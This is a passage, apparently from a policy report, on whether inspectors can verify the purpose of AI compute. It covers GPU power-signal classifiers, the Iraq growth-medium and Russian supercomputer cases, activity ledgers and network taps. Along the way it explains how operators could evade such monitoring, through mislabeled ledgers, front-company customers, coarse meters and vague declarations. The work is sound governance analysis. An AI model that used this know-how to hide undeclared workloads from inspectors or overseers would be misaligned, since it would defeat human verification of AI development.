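Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor of this kind on one H200. The monitor compares the current with earlier recordings of the operator's declared work and raises an alarm when several windows in quick succession don't match. It therefore checks for departures from the declared work, not for training as such. In 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one false alarm.

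That is a great improvement, though a rate estimated from one alarm is uncertain. If every chip in the reference cluster had its own monitor with that rate, the monitors would still raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would do better to combine the readings from chips that work on the same job, since a large training run should set off many monitors at once. A small fine-tuning run would not, so to follow up an isolated alarm, the inspector would have to ask the operator what the job was.

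An alarm from Kimpson's method is evidence that the operator is running something it didn't declare, which may be a violation whatever the purpose. If the operator truthfully declares that its chips run inference for research agents, the current will match the declaration whether the agents are improving a translation service or a tool for breaking into networks.

### Why the labels do not match purposes

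An inspector with a perfect classifier would know at every moment which chips were training and which were running inference, but would still learn little about the program's purpose. One reason is that the classifier's labels don't match what developers mean by "training" and "inference".

Reinforcement learning illustrates the problem. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, something scores the attempts, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers call the attempts rollouts, and producing them is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers generate rollouts with the same inference engines they use for deployment. They must keep generating new ones because the model changes after every update.

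Generating rollouts can take up most of the computing work. *SortedRL* (2026), which proposes a way to schedule rollouts, reports that they can consume 70 percent of the computing resources when the model is allowed up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers used 20 servers to generate rollouts and 8 to update the model. They estimate that inference took about five times as much compute as training, and about 14 times as much in another case.

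The developers of Olmo 3 would say that all 28 servers were training a model. But the 20 servers that generated rollouts ran no backward pass, so a perfect classifier would label them as inference throughout the job. On a system where the same chips alternate between the two tasks, the label would depend on when the measurement was taken. According to *SortedRL*, a single round of rollouts for a model of this size typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, so most 30-second windows would contain only inference. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their training runs, so it is unclear how their classifiers would handle it.

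*Beyond Repeated Sampling* describes a more extreme case, a method that trains a small model to suggest ideas to a larger one. Scoring the suggestions for one problem requires the larger model to write 1,024 answers and a judge to assess each of them. Almost all the compute in this training run is inference by the larger model, which is not itself trained.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade press report, the European Union's guidelines count compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training compute. But a chip that generates text for a training set is physically running inference. An operator and an inspector could therefore agree on every hardware reading and still disagree about how much training had taken place.

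The labels may also become harder to assign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposals for monitoring and controlling chips, warns that classification works only while training and inference have distinct signatures, and that these may become less distinct as the two workloads converge.

Automated AI research adds to the difficulty. A research agent that designs experiments gets the same label, inference, as an agent that answers customers' emails or looks for a way into a rival's network. The trial runs that it starts get the same label as a software company's routine fine-tuning for its clients. (Dividing research compute into activities such as experiments and final training runs takes more information than these labels provide.)

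Strong evidence that a window is training can be weak evidence of the program's purpose. Suppose offensive programs spend an average of 6 percent of their windows on training, and other programs spend 5 percent. An alarm from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier multiplies the odds that a window is training by 32, but the odds that the program is offensive by only 1.12. A perfect classifier would multiply the odds that the program is offensive by 1.2.

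A program's share of training can vary widely even when its purpose stays the same. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes the training of Cantonese language models in two sizes. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, generating text took 37 percent of the time for the smaller model and 23 percent for the larger one. In the second stage, it took 81 and 87 percent. The project's purpose had not changed, but the models were writing longer chains of reasoning. An inspector with millions of windows could measure a program's share of training very precisely. That precision would identify offensive programs if every one had a share of exactly 6 percent and every other program exactly 5 percent, but variation as large as in the Cantonese project would hide a difference of one percentage point.

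Finer labels might do better. The survey of rollouts notes that generating them differs from ordinary serving. Customers send requests when they choose, whereas a developer can start thousands of rollouts together and wait for the slowest to finish. If a classifier could reliably separate these patterns, the inspector could estimate how much of the load came from customers, which would be some evidence of an economic purpose.

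It is too early to say whether this would work. Kimpson and colleagues stress that their method detects a regular schedule and does not establish that the computation is training. They expect honest inference could be similarly regular, for example when an operator evaluates a model in bulk or dedicates a group of servers to reading prompts. Even if an inspector could reliably separate serving from research, they would still not know the purpose of the research, because commercial research can involve the same rollouts, evaluations and trial runs as offensive research.

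### What confidentiality costs the inspector

Rahman and Tajdari call their measurements content-agnostic because the classifier receives power, temperature and activity readings but not the model, its training data or the code. They present this as an advantage, and it is one for their question, because an inspector can find out whether a GPU is training a model without the operator's files.

The same feature makes it harder for an inspector to determine purpose. If one fine-tuning run used software flaws paired with their patches, and another of the same size used the same flaws paired with exploit code, the classifier would label both as training. A monitor that could distinguish the two runs would reveal something about the training data, which the inspector promised the operator it would not do.

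Researchers also build classifiers in ways that make differences in purpose harder to find. Gargiulo and Kulp test their classifier on models it has not seen, and they use features that don't depend on signal strength. In its two-stage form, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier ignores the absolute levels of power and memory use when separating training from inference, so that it doesn't become tied to particular models or chips. These choices are sensible for a tool that has to work in unfamiliar data centers, but they mean that a good classifier gives the same answer when the model and the data change, which is mostly where a difference in purpose would lie.

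Physical signals sometimes reveal the content of a computation. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical measurements of the hardware. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from which "experts", or specialized parts of a model, were active for each token. Baker and colleagues mention that the distribution of the numbers in a calculation slightly affects a chip's power use. So an inspector with precise enough instruments might learn what a program is working on, which could be evidence of its purpose.

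An instrument that can recover a model's parameters or reconstruct users' text from hardware measurements would be inspecting content, and it could be used to steal the model or spy on its users. The operator would have at least as much reason to refuse it as to refuse access to files, because the two sides can agree beforehand on which files the inspector may open.

The operator could also point out that the inspector doesn't need such an instrument to classify workloads. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 percent. Kimpson and colleagues' method can work with two readings a second for a whole facility. An operator could therefore accept slow meters and refuse fast ones without making classification much worse. The slow meters would protect its secrets by leaving out detail, including any that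 might have shown what the work was for.

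## Comparing the quantity with the declared need

An inspector learns more from a total by comparing it with the declared need, the amount that the operator's stated use would require. An operator who holds fifty times that amount has probably left something out of the declaration. This comparison is the strongest way counting has ever revealed a purpose, and two arms control treaties depend on it.

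### The treaty standard

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention deal with materials that have peaceful uses. Hospitals grow bacteria to diagnose infections, and pesticide factories handle some of the same chemicals as weapons plants. A complete ban would stop this work, so the treaties permit the materials for peaceful purposes and use quantity to check the purpose.

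The Biological Weapons Convention bars states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless the state intends them for permitted purposes and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

That condition helps an inspector, who can't observe what a state intends but can observe what it has. A state doesn't satisfy the rule just by naming a permitted purpose. It also has to hold the kinds and amounts of material that the purpose would call for. For the amounts, the inspector needs two numbers, the quantity held, $H$, and the largest quantity that the stated use could plausibly require, $D_{\max}$:

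$$E = \frac{H}{D_{\max}}$$

If $E$ is far above 1, the stated use can't explain the holdings, but the excess doesn't reveal the real use. The operator might have ordered too much by mistake or be hoarding for resale. If $E$ is below 1, the inspector has no reason to doubt the stated use, but no proof of it either, because a weapons program may need only a little material. The treaties therefore also cover the type of material, since some types suit one purpose much better than another.

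### Growth medium in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up any biological weapons and sent inspectors, the UN Special Commission, to check. Iraq maintained that it had never had such weapons. It admitted only to a basic military research program in which 10 people had written 10 papers.

Some of the best evidence against this came from an order for bacterial food. Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium. In an April report, the United Nations (1995) described how an Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosis in hospitals. But by Iraq's own figures, which kept changing, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted them about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years, and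 in five years the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kilograms. Even with that generous ceiling,

$$E = \frac{39{,}000}{200 \times 5} = 39$$

The inspectors didn't need accurate figures to reach this conclusion. Even if the hospitals had used three times as much as Iraq declared, the order would still have been 13 times too large. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts all imports before 1991 at 42 metric tons, but the extra three tons don't change the conclusion.

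The agency had also bought large amounts of only a few types of medium, and they weren't the types that hospitals used most. They suited anthrax and botulinum, two of the bacteria that Iraq's military program had studied. Diagnostic laboratories normally buy medium in packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening, but this medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

Iraq explained the order as a one-time mistake. The value of the evidence depends on how often honest buyers make mistakes like this. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 500 honest importers would place such an order, and one in five weapons programs would. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and an inspector who thought a weapons program was 20 percent likely before learning of the order would think it 96 percent likely afterward. The wrong types and the large drums add less evidence than they seem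 to, because a clerk who confused a hospital order with an industrial one would have got the amount, the types and the packaging wrong together.

Other purchases were harder to explain as part of the same mistake. The inspectors had information that Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990. The Ministry of Health also kept making its usual small purchases, including kilograms of two kinds of medium a few months after the agency had bought more than two tons of the same kinds. If the agency had been buying for the ministry, the ministry would hardly have needed to buy its own.

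The inspectors found about 22 of the 39 tons still in storage. Iraq said that the other 17 tons had gone to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had resupplied the hospitals that lost their stock, although tons of the same medium were still available. Iraq at first produced documents to show the deliveries, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

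Some of the crucial records came from outside Iraq. In December 1994, the inspectors wrote to several governments to ask about sales of biological materials. According to the news agency JTA, intelligence experts told the *New York Times* that Israel supplied copies of documents showing that a British company had sold 10 tons of growth medium.

In April 1995 the inspectors reported only a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the medium and other items for biological weapons and used some of them. They had evidence besides the medium. For example, Iraq said its plant at Al Hakam was for making animal feed, but the design included expensive air filters that a feed plant wouldn't need, and Iraq had built it in great secrecy.

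The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how Iraq admitted to its biological weapons program in stages. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted running an offensive program and producing biological agents, but it denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a written declaration on August 4. Three days later, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programs left the country. On August 17, Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with these agents.

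The evidence about the growth medium was partly responsible for the first admission, which came five weeks before the general left. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the commission's successor, concludes that the inspectors had gathered enough evidence to pressure Iraq into revealing parts of the program. But Iraq also wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, and had offered to discuss the biological question if the prospects for lifting them looked good. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* adds that the evidence about the medium emerged when at least two members of the Security Council were pressing for an end to trade sanctions, and convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major program. So the comparison may have worked partly by making it harder for Iraq to escape the sanctions without an admission.

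### Supercomputers in Russian weapons laboratories

In the 1990s, the US government tried to keep fast computers out of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, because scientists can use them to simulate nuclear explosions. Its export rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that the October 1995 rules divided countries into four tiers. Allies were in the first tier, and countries in the fourth, such as Iran and Iraq, could not buy these computers at all. For Russia, in the third tier, exporters needed a license to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military customer or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian one. Between those limits, the need for a license depended on who the customer was and what the computer was for, and the exporter was responsible for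 finding out. Exporters therefore could not infer a machine's purpose from its speed, and had to know the purpose to determine which limit applied.

In September 1996, the California manufacturer Silicon Graphics sent four machines worth $650,000 to the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. The institute had said it would use them to model water pollution from radioactive material. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) reports that the company shipped the machines without a license after checking that the institute was not on a US list of barred buyers. But the institute was part of Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories. A $7 million IBM system reached another of these laboratories, Arzamas-16, reportedly through a European middleman.

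The four Silicon Graphics machines had a combined speed of about 4,400 MTOPS, which was above the military limit and below the civilian one. A civilian institute studying pollution could have obtained them without a license, but a weapons laboratory needed one, which Washington would probably have refused. The speed was also open to argument, because the machines averaged about 1,100 MTOPS each, below both limits. According to Johnston, Congress's auditors estimated that the laboratory could reach 9,000 or perhaps 14,000 MTOPS by joining the four into a single cluster.

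The sales came to light because Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, told a press conference in January 1997 that his ministry had the computers and meant to use them to simulate nuclear explosions. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for stricter controls, told Congress that probably nobody would have known about the sales if Mikhailov hadn't boasted.

Silicon Graphics could have learned the truth earlier from public sources, though not from the computers. The institute said on its website that it designed nuclear explosives, and a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed it as a weapons design facility.

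Washington had already turned down other applications, also for reasons unrelated to speed. In October 1996 it returned requests from IBM and Convex, another manufacturer, because it couldn't find out enough about how the buyers would use the machines. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that Mikhailov's ministry had earlier said it wanted supercomputers for environmental modeling. In September 1996, Mikhailov wrote that one of the Convex machines would help "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal. GAO's *Export Controls* (1997), testimony from the congressional auditors, describes the same shift in stated purpose, from "civilian purposes" to maintaining the stockpile.

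Both companies pleaded guilty. Silicon Graphics agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and a $182,000 civil penalty, which also covered unrelated export violations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. The settlement included a three-year ban on exports to Russia, which the agency suspended provided the company committed no further violations there. IBM pleaded guilty in July 1998 and agreed to pay $8.67 million, the maximum.

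Under a later agreement between the two governments, the ministry moved the IBM machines from the weapons laboratories to a civilian "open computing center". There were 16 computers, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. Their estimated speed was still 10,000 MTOPS, above even the old civilian limit, but outsiders could now be more confident about who was using them and for what.

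### Why counting worked for medium and failed for computers

The inspectors knew roughly how much growth medium the hospitals needed, and it was a small amount. There is no known limit to the computing power a pollution model could need, because scientists can always make its map finer or its forecast longer, and both take more calculation. The weapons laboratory could therefore have justified almost any computer it was able to buy, so $D_{\max}$ had no definite value.

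There was also no minimum speed below which a computer was safe. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified that building a nuclear weapon doesn't require sophisticated computers, according to the Senate hearing record *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997). He also said that in 1992 the government had treated a 195 MTOPS machine as a supercomputer. Five years later, stores were selling faster personal computers for under $2,000. The government later proposed raising the limit for Russian military customers to 6,500 MTOPS. On speed alone, the four machines at Chelyabinsk-70 would have been well within that limit.

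Growth medium is used up, so the 17 missing tons left a gap in Iraq's stocks that it had to explain. A computer that simulates warheads at night can still model pollution in the morning, so an inspector who counts machines would find none missing. Compute accounting can partly make up for this because it covers calculation as well as machines, but the totals will still agree if the operator declares the warhead simulation as a pollution model of the same size.

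Many users can also share one computer. At the same U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Thad Cochran described a Silicon Graphics machine at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that was available to major scientific institutes across China. He said that some of them might have nothing to do with weapons, but some surely did. Counting the machine doesn't show how much of its time each institute used.

A material's purpose is easiest to judge when it has only one use. In September 1995, Iraq admitted making 65 metric tons of a chemical that, according to the United Nations, was used only to produce the nerve agent VX, so there was no civilian demand to compare the quantity with. AI chips have a great many uses, which makes their purpose much harder to judge.

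Quantity also helped the inspectors in Iraq distinguish defense from offense. Iraq fell back on claiming that it had done a little defensive research, but ten researchers would not have needed tons of growth medium. Quantity is less likely to separate defense from offense in research on software flaws, because defenders and attackers both have to find them. The defender may even need more compute, because it has to find as many flaws as possible, while the attacker may need only one.

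### Compute that serves customers

Some uses of AI compute do resemble the hospital order. Suppose an operator claims that a data center the size of the reference cluster exists to serve paying customers. At 5 percent utilization, its 100,000 chips would produce about $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ tokens in 100 days. At an illustrative average price of \$2 per million tokens, the operator should record about \$430 million in sales. If it records \$4 million, paying customers account for only about 1 percent of the work.

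The number of customers provides another check. To account for the load, twenty million customers would each have to use about 108,000 tokens a day. This is more text than most people would read, but a programmer's coding agents could process it. Twenty million people asking a chatbot a few questions a day would not use enough tokens.

The inspector has to allow for a lot of error. At 40 percent utilization, the same chips would produce eight times as many tokens. Free accounts, discounts and spare capacity for busy hours widen the range further. A threefold or fourfold discrepancy could therefore be innocent, but a hundredfold one would be much harder to explain and would at least show that the operator's account was incomplete.

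An operator could invent customers, just as Iraq invented delivery documents. The inspector would need outside confirmation, for example from banks, payment companies and a sample of the customers. These checks would catch crude fraud, but a government could still set up a front company to buy tokens from its own data center.

Real revenue supports the claim that the operator has an economic purpose, but it doesn't show why the customers, who could include a cyber command, want the output.

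### Research has no known ceiling

An operator who says that the compute was for research is much harder to check. The reference cluster did about $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days. Asked why it needed so much, the operator could give this explanation:

- It tested 1,000 ideas in experiments of $10^{23}$ FLOP each, which took $10^{26}$ FLOP.
- Because the result of a single run can be due to chance, it ran each experiment three times, which brought the total to $3 \times 10^{26}$.
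- Another 500 runs of the same size failed because of bugs, which accounts for the remaining $0.5 \times 10^{26}$.

None of this is suspicious, but with twice as many chips, the operator could have tested 2,000 ideas and given an equally good explanation. Iraq couldn't justify its growth medium this way, because nothing about diagnosis would explain why its hospitals suddenly needed nearly eight tons a year.

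A hospital laboratory can stop testing a sample once it has identified the infection, but AI research has no comparable stopping point because the next experiment might always lead to a better model. The useful amount of compute also depends on competitors, and a company may want more simply because its rivals have more.

In a conventional laboratory, the number of staff roughly limits how much compute the laboratory can use. People can design only so many experiments and study only so many results, so an inspector could reasonably ask how 50 researchers kept 100,000 chips busy. Automated AI research weakens this limit, because an operator with more chips can run more agents to do this work. The declared need can then grow to cover both the agents' own compute and the extra experiments they run.

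For research, $D_{\max}$ is unknown and may be enormous, so the inspector can't show that $E$ is greater than 1. A large holding is about as likely under a commercial program as under an offensive one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Even if research did have a ceiling, an offensive project the size of a fine-tuning run would be too small to show up as an excess.

### What would make the test work for compute

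The best reply to this pessimism is that an inspector doesn't have to accept "research" as a declared use. Many narrower uses do have a ceiling. Suppose a ministry says that it needs the reference cluster to check its own power grid's software for flaws. If the software has 100 million lines of code, at 10 tokens a line, then reading it once takes $10^9$ tokens. The ministry might want its models to go through the code 1,000 times, which would take $10^{12}$. At the low utilization of 5 percent, the cluster could process

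$$E = \frac{2.2 \times 10^{14}}{10^{12}} = 220$$

times as much in 100 days. These figures are invented, but even if the true need were ten times larger, the cluster would still be 22 times too big for the job. A comparison like this could be as damaging to the ministry's account as the hospital figures were to Iraq's.

The reply is right that the difficulty comes from the declared use, and that compute can sometimes be checked against the declared need, as growth medium can. For this check to work, negotiators would have to require declarations specific enough to imply a maximum amount of compute. An operator might have to state how many customers it serves, how much code it scans or which models it trains, and an inspector would have to be able to verify each claim.

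The operator should also declare its needs before the period begins. The United Nations reported that in July 1995, inspectors in Iraq strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the figures for agent production and medium consumption in a draft declaration to account for the missing medium. An operator who already knows the total can work backward to a list of jobs that adds up to it. An advance declaration makes this harder, although a cautious operator could ask for more than it needs.

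Good records would protect honest operators as well as help the inspector. Iraq destroyed many of its weapons and documents without supervision, and UNMOVIC concluded that this made a full accounting impossible. According to the review, a country under inspection may also find it extremely hard to prove that it has nothing left to hide. A company that deletes the records of failed experiments could similarly have a large gap in its compute accounts and no way to show that the gap was harmless.

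The inspector could look for expensive features that the stated use doesn't need, like the air filters at Al Hakam. An operator that says it only runs small models for customers has little reason to pay for very fast connections among thousands of chips. Such connections would suggest that it also trains large models, or plans to. That would be useful evidence of an undeclared activity, but it wouldn't show what the activity was for.

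Cost might also limit how much research an economic purpose can explain. At $2 per chip-hour, another invented price, the reference cluster's 240 million chip-hours cost $480 million. A business has to expect to earn back what it spends, so an economic purpose is hard to believe if the operator has few customers and no investors. The argument is weaker for companies with rich backers, since investors may pay for research years before it produces revenue. Where the argument holds, it shows that somebody is paying for reasons other than profit, but not whether those reasons are defensive or offensive.

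A ministry with something to hide would also know that declaring a narrow use was risky, so it would say it was developing better methods for finding software flaws. There would then again be no ceiling on the compute it could justify. The negotiators could reject that answer, but automated AI research is open-ended, so an honest program might be unable to declare anything narrower. The inspector would then have to ask how much of the compute went to each kind of research.

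## Breaking research compute down by activity

To answer that question, the operator of the reference cluster could give the inspector a ledger that divides the 240 million chip-hours of the past 100 days by activity. In an invented example, it might look like this:

| Activity | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: inference for paying users | 72 | 30% |
| Final training runs: the models the operator releases | 24 | 10% |
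| Experiments: trial runs that test ideas | 72 | 30% |
| Research agents: inference for automated AI research | 48 | 20% |
| Evaluations: tests of what the models can do | 12 | 5% |
| Safety work: research on preventing harm from the models | 12 | 5% |

No power meter could produce this table. Before relying on it, the inspector has to know where the numbers and the labels came from.

### How an operator makes the ledger

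Measuring how much compute each job uses is the easy part of the breakdown. Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and records who submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for the extent to which AI has automated AI research and for the effects of that automation. They expect that leading developers already track their compute meticulously, because developers have to control costs and plan large training runs months ahead.

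Labeling the jobs is harder. The scheduler's record might show that a job ran on 512 chips for nine hours, but somebody has to decide whether it was an experiment, an evaluation or safety work. The researcher who submits the job could choose the label, or the accounts department could give all of one team's jobs the same label. Chan and colleagues suggest using two AI classifiers, one to tag the jobs that staff submit and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. These would read what people and agents wrote, unlike a classifier that works from power readings.

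The operator controls the labels under any method, and even an honest operator has to make arbitrary choices. In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that about 6 percent of its research compute had gone to safety work in a sample week in July. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni, adds that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such compute made up another 4 percent of the total, counting it as safety work would have raised the safety share to about 10 percent. Research on finding software flaws can similarly serve both attack and defense. If an operator counted such research as defensive, its ledger would show no offensive work even though every chip-hour in it was correct.

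The breakdown also depends on the unit. In the example, research agents use twice as many chip-hours as the final training runs. But if the agents' chips run at 5 percent of peak and the training chips at 40 percent, the agents do only a quarter as many FLOP. An operator who wanted the agents to look unimportant could report FLOP, also the unit Chan and colleagues use.

### How an inspector can check the labels

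The rows have to add up to the metered total. Checking the sum can expose missing jobs but not mislabeled ones. Meter readings can also test some labels, because a final training run should produce one steady rhythm across thousands of chips for weeks, but they can't distinguish research agents from evaluations, or experiments from safety research.

For those rows, the inspector could pick jobs at random and ask to see their code and logs. Suppose the ledger covers 100,000 jobs and the inspector examines 1,000 of them. If the operator has mislabeled 5 percent of the jobs, the sample would include about 50 of the mislabeled ones. If it has mislabeled only five jobs, the chance of catching at least one is about 5 percent. If those five were fine-tuning runs like the ones described earlier, on 64 chips each, they would use about 2,100 of the 240 million chip-hours. Sampling jobs in proportion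 to their chip-hours, which is sensible for catching large violations, would then reduce the chance of catching one to below 1 percent.

Chan and colleagues admit that outsiders might struggle to verify figures that a company collects itself. A company that fears government intervention, for instance, could understate its automation. They suggest that independent organizations corroborate the figures or collect the data themselves.

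METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent attempt at this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about it. Anthropic was cooperating. A government would probably show less to an inspector from a rival state, and the inspector's question, what the research is for, seems harder to answer than METR's.

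### Compute distribution and capital share

Two of the 14 metrics are closest to compute accounting. One is metric #12, the distribution of compute usage, which measures how many FLOP go to each stage of AI development, from a model's initial training to experiments and evaluations. It separates internal inference, such as coding and research agents, from external deployment (inference for customers).

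Comparing internal and external inference is the most useful part of the breakdown. If both double, the company may simply have grown, but if only internal inference doubles, AI has probably taken over more of the research. Chan and colleagues warn that more efficient methods, market conditions and pressure from investors can also change the figures. Companies also divide their work differently, so the categories may not match.

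Metric #13, the capital share of research spending, is

$$\frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

In the example, everything except customer service adds up to 168 million chip-hours, which cost \$336 million at \$2 each. If the operator spends another \$84 million on staff and other expenses, the capital share is 80 percent. Replacing enough people with agents to halve that \$84 million would raise the share to 89 percent. But if the price of a chip-hour rose from \$2 to \$3 and nobody lost a job, the share would rise to 86 percent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and add that larger training runs or wasted compute could have the same effect. They suggest reading the two metrics together to see whether the extra money went to inference or training.

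They also concede that many of their metrics lag behind events, so worrying trends may appear only after much of the time to intervene has passed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that nobody knows what value of such a metric would indicate too much risk.

Neither metric measures purpose, although one of Chan and colleagues' main uncertainties is whether automation will speed up defensive capabilities more than offensive ones. A software company and a cyber command that handed the same work to AI agents would both show more internal inference and a higher capital share.

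Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals a developer's resources and how productive its research is. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing even the compute used for their largest training stage. Outsiders can use a company's spending to make a rough estimate of how it divides its compute, as Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, did for OpenAI's compute in 2024. Such an estimate lacks the fine detail about compute use that an inspector would examine for signs of purpose.

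### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In September 2026 both companies published figures about automated research inside their own laboratories, so an inspector can see what a voluntary disclosure contains.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. To measure the first, Anthropic created an R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent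 in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none of the measured areas was fully autonomous.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to check the ratings. If the evaluators confirmed every rating, the public would know more reliably how much of the work Claude led, but the index still would not show who was going to use the results.

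In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each wrote 100 tokens a second with the 100-billion-parameter model assumed earlier, they would occupy about 12,000 of the reference cluster's chips at 5 percent utilization. Real agents also wait for experiments to finish, so they might need fewer. An inspector who found 12,000 chips running inference could therefore be looking at a very large automated research effort, which would be important to know. Anthropic screens every action the agents take and blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions that month, but that figure does not sort the remaining decisions by end use.

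OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the research staff's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight hours of human work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says a later update raised this to 5.7 agent-days per researcher.

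Time spent on an activity does not measure success at it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that in September, agents still needed human help on more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that OpenAI cautioned that its figures were easier to collect than to interpret. OpenAI's later update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents succeeded on their own in 35 percent of such tasks by October, up from 13 percent in March. The rate also varied by type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

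An inspector would have trouble setting a cap on the research-agent row because usage can grow so quickly. The median researcher used a little over \$600 of agent inference a day at list prices in mid-August, and \$2,400 by October. A limit based on honest August usage would have been about four times too low two months later, even though the company's purpose hadn't changed.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Writing code was by far the largest use, and high-level planning was rare. These categories describe how research proceeds, so they would apply equally to an offensive program and a commercial one. According to TechRadar, the company's reasons for automating research include making AI cheaper and defending critical infrastructure, so the same system already has more than one stated purpose.

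A commercial developer can also have users with offensive purposes. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the inference could appear in a ledger as customer service, or not appear at all if the agency ran the model on its own computers. The research that produced the model would look the same in both cases.

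### Traffic across the data center's boundary

Customer service differs from the other rows because its output has to leave the data center. An inspector can check that output with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) estimates that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data center costs, because little traffic crosses the boundary. A group of 256 GPUs might write 385,000 tokens a second for customers, which is 0.77 gigabits a second at about 250 bytes per token. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits a second.

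For the reference cluster, the expected traffic follows from its token output. At 5 percent utilization it writes about 25 million tokens a second. If 30 percent of the chips serve customers, as in the ledger, and each token takes 250 bytes, the traffic should be

$$0.3 \times 2.5 \times 10^{7} \times 250 \times 8 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}$$

or 15 gigabits a second. Suppose the tap shows only 0.3. The customer row would seem to be about fifty times too large. But most of the 250 bytes is packaging that OpenAI's format adds when it sends an answer one token at a time. An operator who sends each answer in one piece might need only about 5 bytes per token, and then 0.3 gigabits would be exactly right. The inspector has to know the format before accusing anyone.

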